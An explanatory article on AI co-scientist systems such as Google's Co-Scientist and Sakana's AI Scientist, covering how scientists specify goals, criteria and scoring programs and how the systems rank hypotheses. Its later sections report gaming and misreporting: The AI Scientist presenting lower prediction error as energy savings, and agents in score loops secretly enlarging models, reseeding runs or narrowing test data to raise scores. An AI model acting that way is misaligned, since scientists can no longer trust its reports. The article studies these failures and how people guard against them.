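# How scientists specify goals and rank hypotheses in AI co-scientist systems

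## What AI co-scientist systems do and where people come in

AI co-scientist systems are programs that take a research goal from a scientist, search the literature, propose hypotheses and return a ranked list for the scientist to choose from. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, code and judgements in response to a prompt. An LLM gives one answer per prompt, so for work that takes many steps, developers turn it into an agent by giving it a role, instructions and tools such as web search, and letting it act several times in a row. A multi-agent system combines several agents with different roles. For example, one writes proposals and another criticises them. The agents often share the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions.

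Google's Co-Scientist is the best documented of these systems. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it closely enough that a reader can follow a run from start to finish. (It has a near-namesake. Coscientist, without the hyphen, is a 2023 system that uses GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and carry them out on robotic equipment, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes.)

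### A run from goal to experiment

A scientist starts a run by writing a research goal, which can be one sentence or come with hundreds of published papers attached. In Gottweis and colleagues' running example, the scientist wants a new hypothesis about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The suspected cause is a chemical change to the nuclear pore complex, the gateway in and out of a cell's nucleus. Co-Scientist converts the goal into a research plan configuration, a structured list of preferences, constraints and evaluation criteria. A Supervisor agent then queues tasks and divides computing time among six specialised agents, which work in parallel.

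The Generation agent searches the web for relevant articles, summarises them and proposes hypotheses that build on the summary. It can also simulate a debate between experts over several turns and keep the resulting hypothesis, or list intermediate assumptions that would together lead to a discovery if they were all true.

The Reflection agent then acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review, without searching the literature, to reject ideas that are plainly flawed or not new. It gives the rest a full review with a literature search. In a deeper check, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, examines each one separately, and judges whether a false assumption invalidates the whole idea or only needs correcting.

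Literature search made the Reflection agent a much better judge of novelty, at least in one test. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that other people had already published, so a good reviewer should have scored them low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 when it relied on the LLM's training alone, and 2.38 when it could search the literature.

Hypotheses then go into a tournament. The Ranking agent compares them two at a time and picks a winner, which raises or lowers each hypothesis's Elo rating, a type of score used to rank chess players. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and decide which ones to compare.

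The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses from those near the top of the ranking, for instance by merging two or by making one easier to test. It leaves the originals in place, so a revision has to win its own matches. The Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. For example, if the goal is a drug for ALS and 90% of reviews mention that a candidate has trouble getting from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent adds that point to the prompt for every later review, to try to keep reviewers from missing it. The text that the agents receive changes from one round to the next, but nobody retrains the model at any stage.

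The cycle of proposing, criticising, ranking and revising repeats until the Supervisor's statistics indicate that the run should end. The scientist gets a ranked shortlist and an overview of promising directions, with suggested experiments. In the biomedical studies that Google published in *Nature*, the software's work ended there, and people did the laboratory work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore concludes that the cell experiments are evidence for the particular hypotheses the researchers tested, but do not show whether the software could have run an experiment itself.

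### The four points of human input

A person can state the goal of such a run, set the criteria, intervene while it is under way, and choose what to test.

Stating the goal is the only step nobody can skip, and it takes little time. Gottweis and colleagues report that an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the prompt for a study of drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

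The criteria are easier to overlook, because the system supplies them if the scientist does not. By default, Co-Scientist looks for hypotheses that match the goal and are plausible, novel, testable and safe. Scientists can add to these criteria or adjust them for a particular goal. Any change affects both the reviews and the tournament, which use the same criteria. A scientist who would prefer a less novel idea that a student can test in a week to a more novel one that needs a new laboratory should probably say so at the start.

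During the run, the scientist can refine the goal, review hypotheses or add their own ideas. All of this is optional, and a run with no human feedback still produces a shortlist.

Finally, scientists choose what to test. In the leukaemia study this took roughly three hours, bringing the total expert time for setup and final review to about four hours. Gottweis and colleagues add that the scientists involved thought the system had done work that would otherwise have taken them days or weeks. Neither figure includes the laboratory experiments, which take most of the time and money.

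That cost is why the order of the shortlist matters. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and high demand for checking AI output. Many of the study's authors work at Google. If a laboratory can test only five ideas and the software offers hundreds, the scientist can pick any of them but is unlikely to read far enough to find a good one near the bottom.

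### Automated scientists, chatbots and literature tools

A co-scientist system returns untested proposals, which a scientist can judge before anyone spends money on an experiment. After choosing a hypothesis, an automated scientist system also writes the code, runs the analysis or experiment, interprets the results and often writes the paper, so the scientist's main chance to object comes after the work is done.

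Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, think this second arrangement makes poor use of the scientist. They say the person supplies an objective and some data, then the system decides what to investigate and compresses a long series of decisions into a final report. They are arguing for their own design, which lets a scientist step in between rounds, but their description of people's role in these systems seems fair.

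Some systems fall between the two. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) explains how Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes a hypothesis, suggests an experiment, analyses the data and uses the findings to ask a new question. Robin covers more of the research cycle than the Co-Scientist in the *Nature* studies, but researchers must still take part in every round, at least to carry out the experiments.

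With an ordinary chatbot, the user decides every next step. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent only if it chooses the next action itself within at least one stage of research, which excludes single prompts in a process that a human drives throughout. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do much more than a chatbot within one task, but Queen and colleagues point out that the scientist still has to break a long investigation into tasks and keep track of the evidence across them.

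Literature-summary tools, often sold as "deep research", search many sources and summarize them in a report with citations. Co-Scientist does something similar as an early step, but its purpose is to propose something that the literature does not yet contain.

Plain chatbots can also propose hypotheses, and there is little direct evidence from human experts on how much the extra machinery of a co-scientist system adds. Gottweis and colleagues asked specialists to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three plain LLMs on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top and 4 the bottom, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. The result favors Co-Scientist but is much too small to settle the question, and Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies. The plain models they tested also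 date from around the start of 2025. Current models are far stronger, and a Co-Scientist built on them would be too.

### From The AI Scientist to DiscoveryAgent

Machines that form and test hypotheses are older than LLMs. Ding and colleagues trace them back to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which ran its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments on yeast genes. One of the first systems built on LLMs was among the most automated, so these systems did not start as modest assistants and work up to full automation.

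In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, which automated a whole machine-learning project. It came up with an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted a paper, which an LLM then reviewed. Later in 2024, James Zou's group at Stanford University and its collaborators introduced the Virtual Lab. An agent acting as principal investigator held meetings with specialist agents, while a human researcher gave high-level guidance.

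Google announced Co-Scientist in February 2025. It then planned to let selected research institutions try the system through a trusted tester programme, according to The Decoder's *Google develops AI research assistant to accelerate scientific discoveries*. Robin and Kosmos appeared the same year. Kosmos is an automated scientist system that takes a dataset and an objective and returns its discoveries at the end of the run.

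*Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026. The press release, carried by Nature Asia, presented both as tools to assist researchers rather than replace them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind presented an extended Co-Scientist that also plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and writes papers. According to a news summary on the Japanese site TechFeed, people led the work in materials science, shared it with the system in biology, and left it to the system in computer science. So Co-Scientist can now be a co-scientist system in one project and an automated scientist system in another, and readers can no longer tell from the name alone how much the scientists decided.

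By contrast, DiscoveryAgent, which Queen and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses agents that investigate one hypothesis at a time on their own. Between rounds, a scientist can inspect the evidence and then select, edit or replace the next hypothesis. The system can also run without a scientist, which lets researchers compare steered and unsteered runs.

### Who can use Co-Scientist now

Individual researchers can use Co-Scientist through Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool from Google Labs. It is one of three prototypes that Google's *Gemini for Science* introduced. The tool asks the user questions about the goal, runs for up to several hours and emails the user when the report is ready. The report lists the proposals in order of Elo rating and also sorts them into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable".

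Access is limited, and Google's pages are not entirely clear about how. In late August 2026, Google told researchers in *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* to fill in an interest form, which did not guarantee them a place. But in June, Google had listed the tool among the benefits of AI Ultra, its most expensive subscription for individuals. The two may be compatible, since runs use credits of the kind that subscribers can buy, but Google doesn't explain on either page whether a subscriber can skip the form.

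Companies and public laboratories have a separate enterprise version. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories among the organisations that have previewed it. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* documents it for business customers but does not specify who is eligible.

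Hypothesis Generation gives users the part of Co-Scientist that proposes and ranks hypotheses, and its reports contain ideas for experiments rather than results. Google states in its policy for these tools that they are not meant to automate the entire research process. It holds users responsible for checking every claim and for any testing that follows.

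## Goals stated in ordinary language

Adding or omitting a few words in a research goal can affect which hypotheses Co-Scientist ranks highest.

### What a goal may contain

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a goal can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The scientist can also include constraints from their own laboratory. For example, one version of the ALS goal mentions that the team can use iPSCs, which are adult cells that biologists have reset so that they can grow into other types, such as nerve cells. Including this detail should make the system less likely to propose experiments that the team can't do.

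A scientist can also direct the search by attaching a small collection of papers for Co-Scientist to follow up. The system can then favour methods of generating hypotheses that draw on those papers. It can also search a private store of papers and experimental data, which could help a lot in some fields because Co-Scientist otherwise relies on open-access literature. It misses work behind paywalls and has little access to negative results, so it may propose something the scientist's own group already knows doesn't work.

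The published goals vary widely. One, three sentences long, is about cf-PICIs, a family of mobile DNA elements in bacteria. The question is why the same cf-PICI turns up in different bacterial species when related elements do not. The goal includes nothing about laboratories, budgets or the form of the answer. But the comparison with related elements strongly constrains the answer, because an explanation that applied equally well to them would not answer the question.

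The other goal, on acute myeloid leukaemia, is closer to a specification. The task is to find an existing drug that nobody has tested against this leukaemia. The drug should stop leukaemia cells, particularly the laboratory cell line MOLM-13, from multiplying and do little harm to healthy cells. The answer must also suggest concentrations for an IC50 assay, which finds the dose that cuts cell viability by half, and explain how the drug works and how safe it is.

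### From prose to criteria

Co-Scientist writes the research plan configuration before any agent proposes a hypothesis. The configuration lists preferences, constraints, evaluation criteria and short labels called attributes, such as "novelty". It can specify, for instance, whether the system should propose only novel hypotheses.

Gottweis and colleagues define the five default criteria as follows:

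- **Alignment:** the output must match the goals, preferences and constraints that the scientist defined.
- **Plausibility:** the output should have no readily apparent flaws. It may contradict earlier literature, but it has to state the contradiction and justify it.
- **Novelty:** the output should build on the literature and go beyond summarising it.
- **Testability:** an experiment should be able to test the output within the scientist's constraints.
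- **Safety:** the output should not enable unsafe, unethical or harmful research.

Whether a hypothesis counts as testable and aligned with the goal depends heavily on how the scientist writes the goal. If the goal contains no constraints, "testable" may just mean that some laboratory somewhere could run the experiment. A hypothesis can also easily align with a vague goal.

The published prompts show where the parsed items go. Each prompt is a template with named gaps, which the software fills in for each run. The Generation agent's prompts have one gap for the goal and another for the preferences, which appear under a heading such as "Criteria for a strong hypothesis". The attributes go into the sentences themselves, so an agent might be told to produce a "novel, feasible" hypothesis. The prompts for the Ranking agent, for revising hypotheses and for summarising reviews also include the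 goal and the preferences. No template has a gap labelled for constraints. These may go into the gaps for "instructions" or "notes", but Gottweis and colleagues don't specify this.

It is less clear how much the criteria affect the reviews. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system uses them throughout its automatic evaluation, which should include reviews, but the only Reflection prompt they published has no placeholder for the goal or the preferences. That prompt is for only one of several kinds of review, and asks whether a hypothesis explains the observations in an article. In their pseudocode, the instruction for a full review mentions only novelty and correctness. A scientist who adds an unusual criterion, such as low cost, can therefore be fairly confident that it affects the ranking, but somewhat less confident that the reviews will consider it.

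### The ALS goal, item by item

Gottweis and colleagues publish one goal alongside its parsed configuration. The goal, stated in under 40 words, is to propose a novel hypothesis about a key factor or process that causes ALS, related to the phosphorylation of a nucleoporin, with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. Nucleoporins are the proteins that make up the nuclear pore complex, and phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group, which can change how a protein behaves.

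The configuration does not record where each item came from, but a comparison of the two texts makes most of the origins fairly clear.

| Item in the configuration | Scientist's words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Preference: a novel hypothesis | "Develop a novel hypothesis" | Stated |
| Preference: a detailed mechanism of action | "Explain mechanism of action in detail" | Stated |
| Attribute: novelty | "novel" | Stated, and also a default |
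| Attribute: feasibility | "a feasible experiment" | Inferred: the scientist asked only for the experiment to be feasible |
| Constraint: should be correct | None | Probably a default, close to plausibility |
| Constraint: should be novel | "novel" | Stated, and also a default |
| No entry | A cause of ALS | Stated, but only in the goal |
| No entry | Phosphorylation of a nucleoporin | Stated, but only in the goal |
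| No entry | An experiment to test the hypothesis | Stated, but only in the goal |

The parser adds very little here. It lists novelty three times, extends "feasible" from the experiment to the whole hypothesis, and adds that the answer should be correct. Apart from the request for a mechanism, the same configuration would suit almost any goal in biology.

The configuration leaves out the scientific subject, but most prompts still give it to the agents by including the goal next to the criteria. A hypothesis about the wrong part of the cell should therefore lose on alignment. However, some published outputs suggest that the agents did not always treat the subject as a firm limit.

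In the sample hypothesis, stress on the cell chemically alters two nucleoporins, Nup98 and Nup62. The altered nucleoporins trap TDP-43, a protein that builds up in the wrong place in most people with ALS, and the trapped protein disrupts transport into and out of the nucleus. The hypothesis is a little broader than the request because it includes a second kind of chemical change besides phosphorylation. The Reflection agent still criticised it for focusing too narrowly on particular nucleoporins and modifications, and for possibly neglecting broader processes in the cell. This criticism is odd because the scientist had asked for a narrow focus on this part of the cell.

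The sample tournament match has a similar problem. The losing idea was about a general stress response and lipids elsewhere in the cell. In the abridged debate that Gottweis and colleagues published, the simulated experts objected to its weak evidence and technical difficulty, but none pointed out that it seemed to have nothing to do with nuclear pores.

These examples may not all come from the same run. The goal printed with the sample hypothesis is shortened and worded differently from the one in the table, so the agents may have been working from a looser goal. If they were working from the original, it would have helped to repeat the subject as an explicit constraint, such as rejecting any hypothesis that does not start with the phosphorylation of a nucleoporin.

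### How detail narrows the search

Google's own test goals were much more structured than the ALS example. Seven specialists wrote 15 research goals in their own fields, along with their best guesses at the answers (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*). Each goal had a title and separate entries for goals, preferences, attributes and constraints. The specialists therefore did by hand much of what the parser does for a goal written in plain prose. Results on these 15 goals show what Co-Scientist can do with a careful brief from an expert, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles a single-sentence goal.

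A scientist can narrow the search much further by giving the system a closed list of possible answers. In a study of drug repurposing (finding new uses for existing drugs), Gottweis and colleagues restricted Co-Scientist to a curated list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. That allows at most 78,200 drug-cancer pairs, so the system could search them systematically. They report review scores for 40,696 pairs, of which 1,778 scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

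The goal for this study also specified what each proposal should cover, including the drug's known mechanism, the cancers it might treat, its current approved uses, and earlier research on repurposing it. Gottweis and colleagues kept the system to the list partly through the wording of the goal and partly by changing the prompts of the Generation and Ranking agents. Someone who only types in a goal presumably can't change those prompts. But the agents can search public databases for the members of some closed sets, such as all drugs approved in the United States or all known cell receptors of a certain type, so ordinary users may be able to set a similar limit.

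For leukaemia drugs, the researchers also wrote a long clinical framework for assessing candidates. They introduce it as having six parts, although the published version lists only five:

1. the patient's age, general fitness, other illnesses and earlier treatment
2. the genetic risk group of the leukaemia
3. the cell lines and laboratory tests to use
4. side effects and effects on unintended targets
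5. dosing, breakdown of the drug in the body, and interactions with other medicines

The framework contains much medical judgement. For example, it includes advice against intensive chemotherapy for patients over 75 and an instruction to comment on which age groups a drug would suit. A general criterion such as "clinically useful" would leave all of these judgements to the model.

In one example from Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist suggested the drug binimetinib for older or frail patients whose leukaemia had returned or no longer responded to venetoclax, a standard treatment. One of its reasons was that the body processes binimetinib through the enzyme UGT1A1. Many other drugs depend on a different enzyme, CYP3A4, and interact badly with the antifungal medicines leukaemia patients often take.

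This is a useful point for a doctor, but the researchers had already called interactions with antifungals a critical consideration in their framework and told the system to comment on them. Co-Scientist supplied the fact about binimetinib and connected it to a group of patients. With only one worked case and no comparison with a run that lacked the framework, it is hard to tell how much the framework improved the answer.

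Detailed goals can still contain imprecise words. The leukaemia goal described earlier asks for an "existing drug". In their glossary, Gottweis and colleagues define a repurposing candidate as an existing drug with an established safety profile. Yet one of Co-Scientist's candidates was KIRA6, which, according to the proposal, had never been through clinical trials and had limited safety data. The Reflection agent listed its safety as unknown but gave the idea 4 out of 5 for plausibility. If the scientist wanted a medicine that doctors already prescribe, asking for an "approved" drug would have ruled out KIRA6.

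### When two scientists would read a goal differently

A goal is underspecified when it allows several readings that call for different answers. The ALS goal has this problem with the word "causes".

Two scientists might submit the same text but want different things. The first wants to know how the disease begins, so the change in the nucleoporin has to come before the other damage and cause it. The second wants a drug target and would accept a change that appears later, as long as it makes the disease worse. A hypothesis about late damage to the nuclear pore could be excellent for the second scientist but useless for the first. The first scientist also needs experiments that follow cells over time to see which change comes first, while the second could start with diseased cells and test whether reversing the change helps them.

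The parser has to settle what "causes" means, ask about it or leave it open. In the published example it left the meaning open, as the configuration contains nothing about it. The two published versions of the goal also differ here, as the one printed with the sample hypothesis refers to a factor that "contributes to ALS progression".

The agents then had to deal with the ambiguity themselves. The Meta-review agent summarised the criticisms of the ALS hypotheses and found that reviewers very often questioned whether a proposed mechanism started the disease or resulted from it. It said later hypotheses should provide evidence about the order of events, which would suit the first scientist. But it also advised that presenting a mechanism as a significant contributing factor is often better than presenting it as the "key switch" for the disease. That caution is scientifically sensible, but it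 moves the search towards the second scientist's reading, a shift neither scientist chose.

In the published pseudocode, the system parses the goal, saves the plan and creates the first task for the Generation agent, with no step for a person to check the result. Showing the configuration to the scientist for approval would help only partly. The scientist would find nothing wrong with "novelty" and "feasibility", and would have to notice that something was missing, which is harder than spotting a mistake.

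Asking the user questions is probably a better remedy, and Google's Hypothesis Generation tool does this before a run. A scientist can also refine the goal later, after seeing what the first hypotheses get wrong. The easiest fix is to add a sentence at the start, such as "By a cause, I mean a change that occurs before TDP-43 starts to build up."

### Goals that the system refuses

Co-Scientist checks every goal for safety when the scientist submits it and rejects those it classifies as potentially unsafe. A goal that passes can still lead to a dangerous idea, so the system also reviews each hypothesis for safety. It keeps unsafe hypotheses out of the tournament, stops developing them and does not show them to the user. The Meta-review agent also monitors the research's overall direction and can alert the user if it seems to be becoming unsafe.

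To test the first check, Gottweis and colleagues used frontier LLMs to put together 1,200 adversarial research goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones. The safe goals are needed because a filter that rejected everything would stop all the dangerous requests but be useless to scientists. Research on antibiotic resistance, for instance, can involve the same organisms and methods as an attempt to make a germ harder to treat.

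Gottweis and colleagues report that the system passed all the checks. If this means that it let through none of the 1,200 adversarial goals, its true miss rate for such goals is probably below about 0.25%, by the usual rule of thumb for zero failures in a sample. That is a good result, but it covers only the kinds of attack in the set. Gottweis and colleagues do not report testing whether a determined person could split a dangerous project into several innocent-looking goals. They call the analysis preliminary and have not released the goals publicly, although other researchers can request them.

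Google did more work on the screen before offering the tool to individual researchers. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported independent evaluations of how people could misuse Co-Scientist in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research. It used the findings to develop custom classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that flag unethical goals and reduce the chance that the system reveals unsafe information. The announcement gives no error rates, so scientists in sensitive fields can't tell from it how often the classifiers block legitimate work.

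### Meeting agendas in the Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab, the Stanford system from 2024, also takes instructions in ordinary language, but over a series of meetings. The researcher writes an agenda for each meeting and can add questions the agents must answer and rules they must follow. The agents have assigned specialties, such as immunology or computational biology. In the main demonstration, they designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

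By the developers' count, the researcher wrote a little over 1% of the words in that project, and the agents wrote the rest. But word count is a poor measure of who controlled the work. An agenda of a few dozen words can set the subject of a discussion thousands of words long, just as the short ALS goal started a long chain of hypotheses, reviews and debates.

The two systems differ more in when the researcher has to be specific. A Co-Scientist user can write one goal and leave the system to break it into tasks. A Virtual Lab researcher decides the purpose of each meeting, which makes an ambiguous word in the first agenda easier to catch before the second meeting. If the agents misunderstand which nanobodies to start from, the researcher can read their answer and write a stricter rule for the next meeting. Gottweis and colleagues describe the Virtual Lab as similar in spirit to Co-Scientist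 but consider it unclear how well the Virtual Lab would work on other problems. Applying it to a new problem also takes more planning, because the researcher has to decide which meetings to hold and in what order.

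## Goals given as code, data or a scoring program

A scientist can also state a goal as working code, a dataset or a program that computes a score. These forms are more exact than prose, but they can make the search narrower or broader than the scientist intended.

### A code template

The first version of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's machine-learning system, builds its projects on a small experiment that already works. One example is code that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*).

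In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the system on the topic of reducing the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had assumed that a written prompt would be enough, but they had to supply a template with several parts.

| Part of the template | What it contains | In the test by Beel and colleagues |
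|---|---|---|
| Prompt file | The research goal in prose | Reduce the carbon footprint of recommender systems |
| `experiment.py` | The data, the model, its training and its evaluation | An algorithm that predicts film ratings, with prediction error as the measure |
| `plot.py` | Code that draws charts of the results | Line charts |
| Seed ideas | Example ideas, each with ratings for interestingness, feasibility and novelty | Two ideas for saving computation |
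| LaTeX files | The layout of the finished paper | Sakana's defaults |

An undergraduate with strong Python skills spent about 15 hours building the template and another five installing the software. A second template would probably take less time, but the clinician who wrote Co-Scientist's leukaemia goal needed less than an hour.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) prints one code template in full. The code trains a diffusion model, which learns to generate new data that resemble its training data, on four sets of points in a plane, including a circle and a dinosaur. For each set, it records the training time, the time needed to generate samples, the model's error, and how much the generated points as a group differ from the real ones. The template's writer has therefore chosen the type of model, the data, the scale of the experiment and four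 measures of success.

The system chooses what to change. Its prompt for new ideas includes the whole experiment file and an instruction to propose only what it can feasibly investigate with that code, without other data or resources. It then has up to five runs to test an idea. The system can edit any part of the file, so the original code doesn't strictly limit what it investigates. Lu and colleagues report that it often collects measurements that were not in the template.

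In Beel and colleagues' test, the template seems to have strongly influenced the ideas. Their starting algorithm uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers, and learns those numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training method. Eight of the system's ten ideas have matrix factorisation or SGD in their titles, although the written goal covered recommender systems in general. The system also made only small changes to the code. The first round of edits to an idea made the file 8% longer on average, and later rounds added even less.

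The code can also conflict with the written goal. In one paper, The AI Scientist claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a lower prediction error and a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, but memory use had increased. The prompt file was about energy, but the experiment's main measure was prediction error, and the system presented a lower error as progress towards the goal. A template that recorded energy use might have prevented this.

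The system's automated reviewer criticised the papers for using a single small dataset, which was the only one Beel and colleagues had put in the template. The template's ratings of the seed ideas, such as 8 out of 10 for interestingness, had no apparent effect, and Beel and colleagues saw no sign that they taught the system about a user's taste.

### A topic description

The second version of The AI Scientist starts from a description of a topic and needs no code from the user. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) used the theme of a workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning, taken from the workshop's website.

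From this theme, the system generated about 20 ideas, all on core topics in machine learning. The researchers realised only after seeing them that they wanted something more applied, so they changed the prompt to favour uses of deep learning in areas such as agriculture, finance and public health. This small change was enough to move the search to different fields, and the system generated about 20 more ideas. One of the three papers they eventually submitted is about detecting crop pests, and presumably came from this second batch.

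For each idea, the system writes a short proposal with a hypothesis, related work, a list of experiments, and possible risks and limitations. It then writes the starting code itself, although the prompt for new ideas still contains an instruction to begin from "the provided codebase", apparently a leftover from the first version. Immediately after the idea is ready, the system also uses an LLM to define its own measures of success, which help determine when it can stop tuning its code and begin the main experiments.

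Scientists have some influence over the data because they can edit the prompt's list of ten example datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, or add their own files. But the system can depart from the data it proposed to use. The paper that passed peer review at the workshop began as a plan to test a training method on two standard benchmarks, then on translation and on turning questions into a formal language. The finished paper used only artificial arithmetic problems.

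When the researchers inspected the code for that paper, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so a model could get those items right by remembering them. With a code template, a person normally writes the code that loads and splits the data, and can check it once for every idea that follows. The second version saves that work, but someone must then check the data handling separately for each paper.

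### A dataset and an open question

The scientist gives Kosmos data and a rough idea of what they want to learn from it, and Kosmos chooses which hypotheses to test, how to test them and which findings to follow up. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, group Kosmos with the second version of The AI Scientist because people using either system mainly set the question and evaluate the final output.

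Suppose a hospital uploads its patient records and asks what predicts a long stay. One run might focus on patients' other illnesses, another on staffing and a third on the day of admission. All three would answer the question, but a manager who can change only staffing would find just the second useful. The manager could specify staffing in prose, since the system can't determine from the data alone which causes the hospital can change.

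The dataset also limits what the system can discover. If the hospital never recorded whether patients live alone, the system can't learn from the records that this matters. It might instead attribute the effect to something correlated with living alone, such as age. A scientist who knows how the hospital collected the data is more likely to notice this than a system that has only the table.

Even a precise objective leaves many decisions open. Queen and colleagues gave several systems the same task of sorting variable stars into seven types from measurements of their changing brightness. Kosmos built a classifier that used 175 features of the measurements, while DiscoveryAgent, running without a scientist, used 46. Their balanced accuracies, which weight each type of star equally, were 85.1% and 86.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test measured only accuracy, but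 an astronomer who wanted to understand what distinguishes the types would probably prefer the classifier with fewer features.

Kosmos returns a record of its analyses, but Queen and colleagues, who built a competing system, complain that such records often bury the agents' reasoning in large notebooks. If they are right, a scientist who receives an unexpected answer may have trouble finding where the system chose one direction over another.

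### A program that computes a score

The most precise way to state a goal is to write a program that scores every attempt. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, repeatedly modifies code and uses the scores to decide which versions to develop further. It has improved on a well-known method for multiplying matrices, a task in which a program can check that the answer is correct and count the steps.

*Autoresearch*, a simple loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses the same idea. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a description of the task and a measure of success, changes the training code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change only if the score improves. It can do this overnight without asking anyone, because the program keeps or rejects every change automatically.

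Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, used a loop of this kind to improve the hotel search of a large travel platform. Their score was the average of six AUC values, one for each combination of three kinds of user behaviour and two kinds of search. An AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a hotel that the user clicked on, above a randomly chosen negative one. Wu and Hsieh think this score mattered more to the loop than any of the agents, because both people and software could use it to decide whether to keep a change.

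But a strict rule of keeping only improvements can throw away good ideas. A model designed by people had gained 0.118 points over an older baseline. When the agents joined several separate histories of user behaviour into one long sequence, the gain fell to 0.068. Wu and Hsieh had allowed the loop to continue with a change that lowered the score, and the agents found that the model had been learning in steps that were too large. With smaller steps the gain rose to 0.159, and after more changes it reached 0.201. A strict loop would probably have dropped the long sequence after its first result. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences between versions may be noise.

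### What the search favours when the score omits something

Zhang and colleagues' own project gives a good formula for a worked example. Their agents design navigation policies, the programs that steer a simulated four-legged robot through a field of obstacles to a target. The score is a weighted average of the robot's success rates at six obstacle densities:

$$S = \frac{2\,(S_{0.01} + S_{0.02} + S_{0.04}) + 3\,S_{0.08} + 4\,S_{0.12} + 5\,S_{0.16}}{18}$$

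Here $S_{0.16}$ is the percentage of trials in which the robot succeeds with 0.16 obstacles per square metre, and the other subscripts are also obstacle densities. The weights make one percentage point in the densest field count as much as 2.5 points in the sparsest.

Suppose a scientist also wants the robot to arrive quickly, but the formula has no term for travel time. The numbers below are invented, and for now we can treat them as exact.

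| Policy | Success rates, sparsest to densest field (%) | Average travel time | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 95, 94, 92, 84, 72, 60 | 20 s | 77.9 | Starting point |
| A: stops often to look for a gap | 95, 94, 92, 84, 80, 68 | 40 s | 81.9 | Keep |
| B: A with fewer stops | 95, 94, 92, 84, 80, 67 | 22 s | 81.6 | Discard |
| C: A with even more stops | 95, 94, 92, 84, 80, 69 | 70 s | 82.2 | Keep |

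The loop keeps A because it succeeds more often in dense fields. It then rejects B, which is almost as successful and nearly twice as fast, and accepts C, which takes 30 seconds longer but raises the success rate by one percentage point. Most scientists would choose B. The score has no penalty for time, so the loop will accept any slowdown in the robot for a small gain in success.

The scientist could add travel time to the score, but would have to decide how many extra seconds to accept for each percentage point gained in success rate. People who judge results by eye rarely have to quantify such a trade-off. Setting a maximum travel time, such as 25 seconds, is easier and would be enough here.

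Wu and Hsieh ran into this problem in practice because their score did not include how much computation the model needed. The main calculation in their type of model grows with the square of the sequence's length, so one sequence of 200 items needs about five times as much of it as five sequences of 40. The long sequence scored higher, but the company could use it only if the search stayed fast enough, which somebody had to check separately. An average can also hide a loss in one of its parts. If the model gets much better at predicting clicks and slightly worse at predicting bookings, the score goes up, even though the company may care more about bookings.

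Some score improvements are not real. Wu and Hsieh found that an agent occasionally wrote faulty code that raised the score, for instance by making the model larger without reporting it. Zhang and colleagues mention loops that improve the score by changing the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) or by testing on a narrower set of data. Changing the seed works because scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues run 100 trials at each density, so if the trials are independent, the current policy's score in the table has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A loop that tries many seeds and keeps the best result will soon raise the score by a point or two without improving the policy.

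To limit this, Zhang and colleagues fixed the score and also barred the agents from changing the robot's sensor, the simulator's physics, the obstacle density during training, the size of the core network and the evaluation itself. The agents could change the training method, the training rewards and any extra modules around the core network. A code-review agent checked every experiment against these rules before it ran. Promising designs got two more runs with new seeds.

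Fixing the size of the core network would have ruled out at least the simplest form of the bug Wu and Hsieh found. But such rules cover only settings the scientist can list in advance. Travel time depends on the whole design, so the scientist has to measure it before the loop can account for it.

### A dataset without a question

AutoDiscovery can start from a dataset with no stated question. It looks for the results with the most Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a result changes an LLM's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. The LLM gives one estimate before the system tests the hypothesis on the data and another after seeing the result. A large change counts whether the hypothesis turns out to be true or false.

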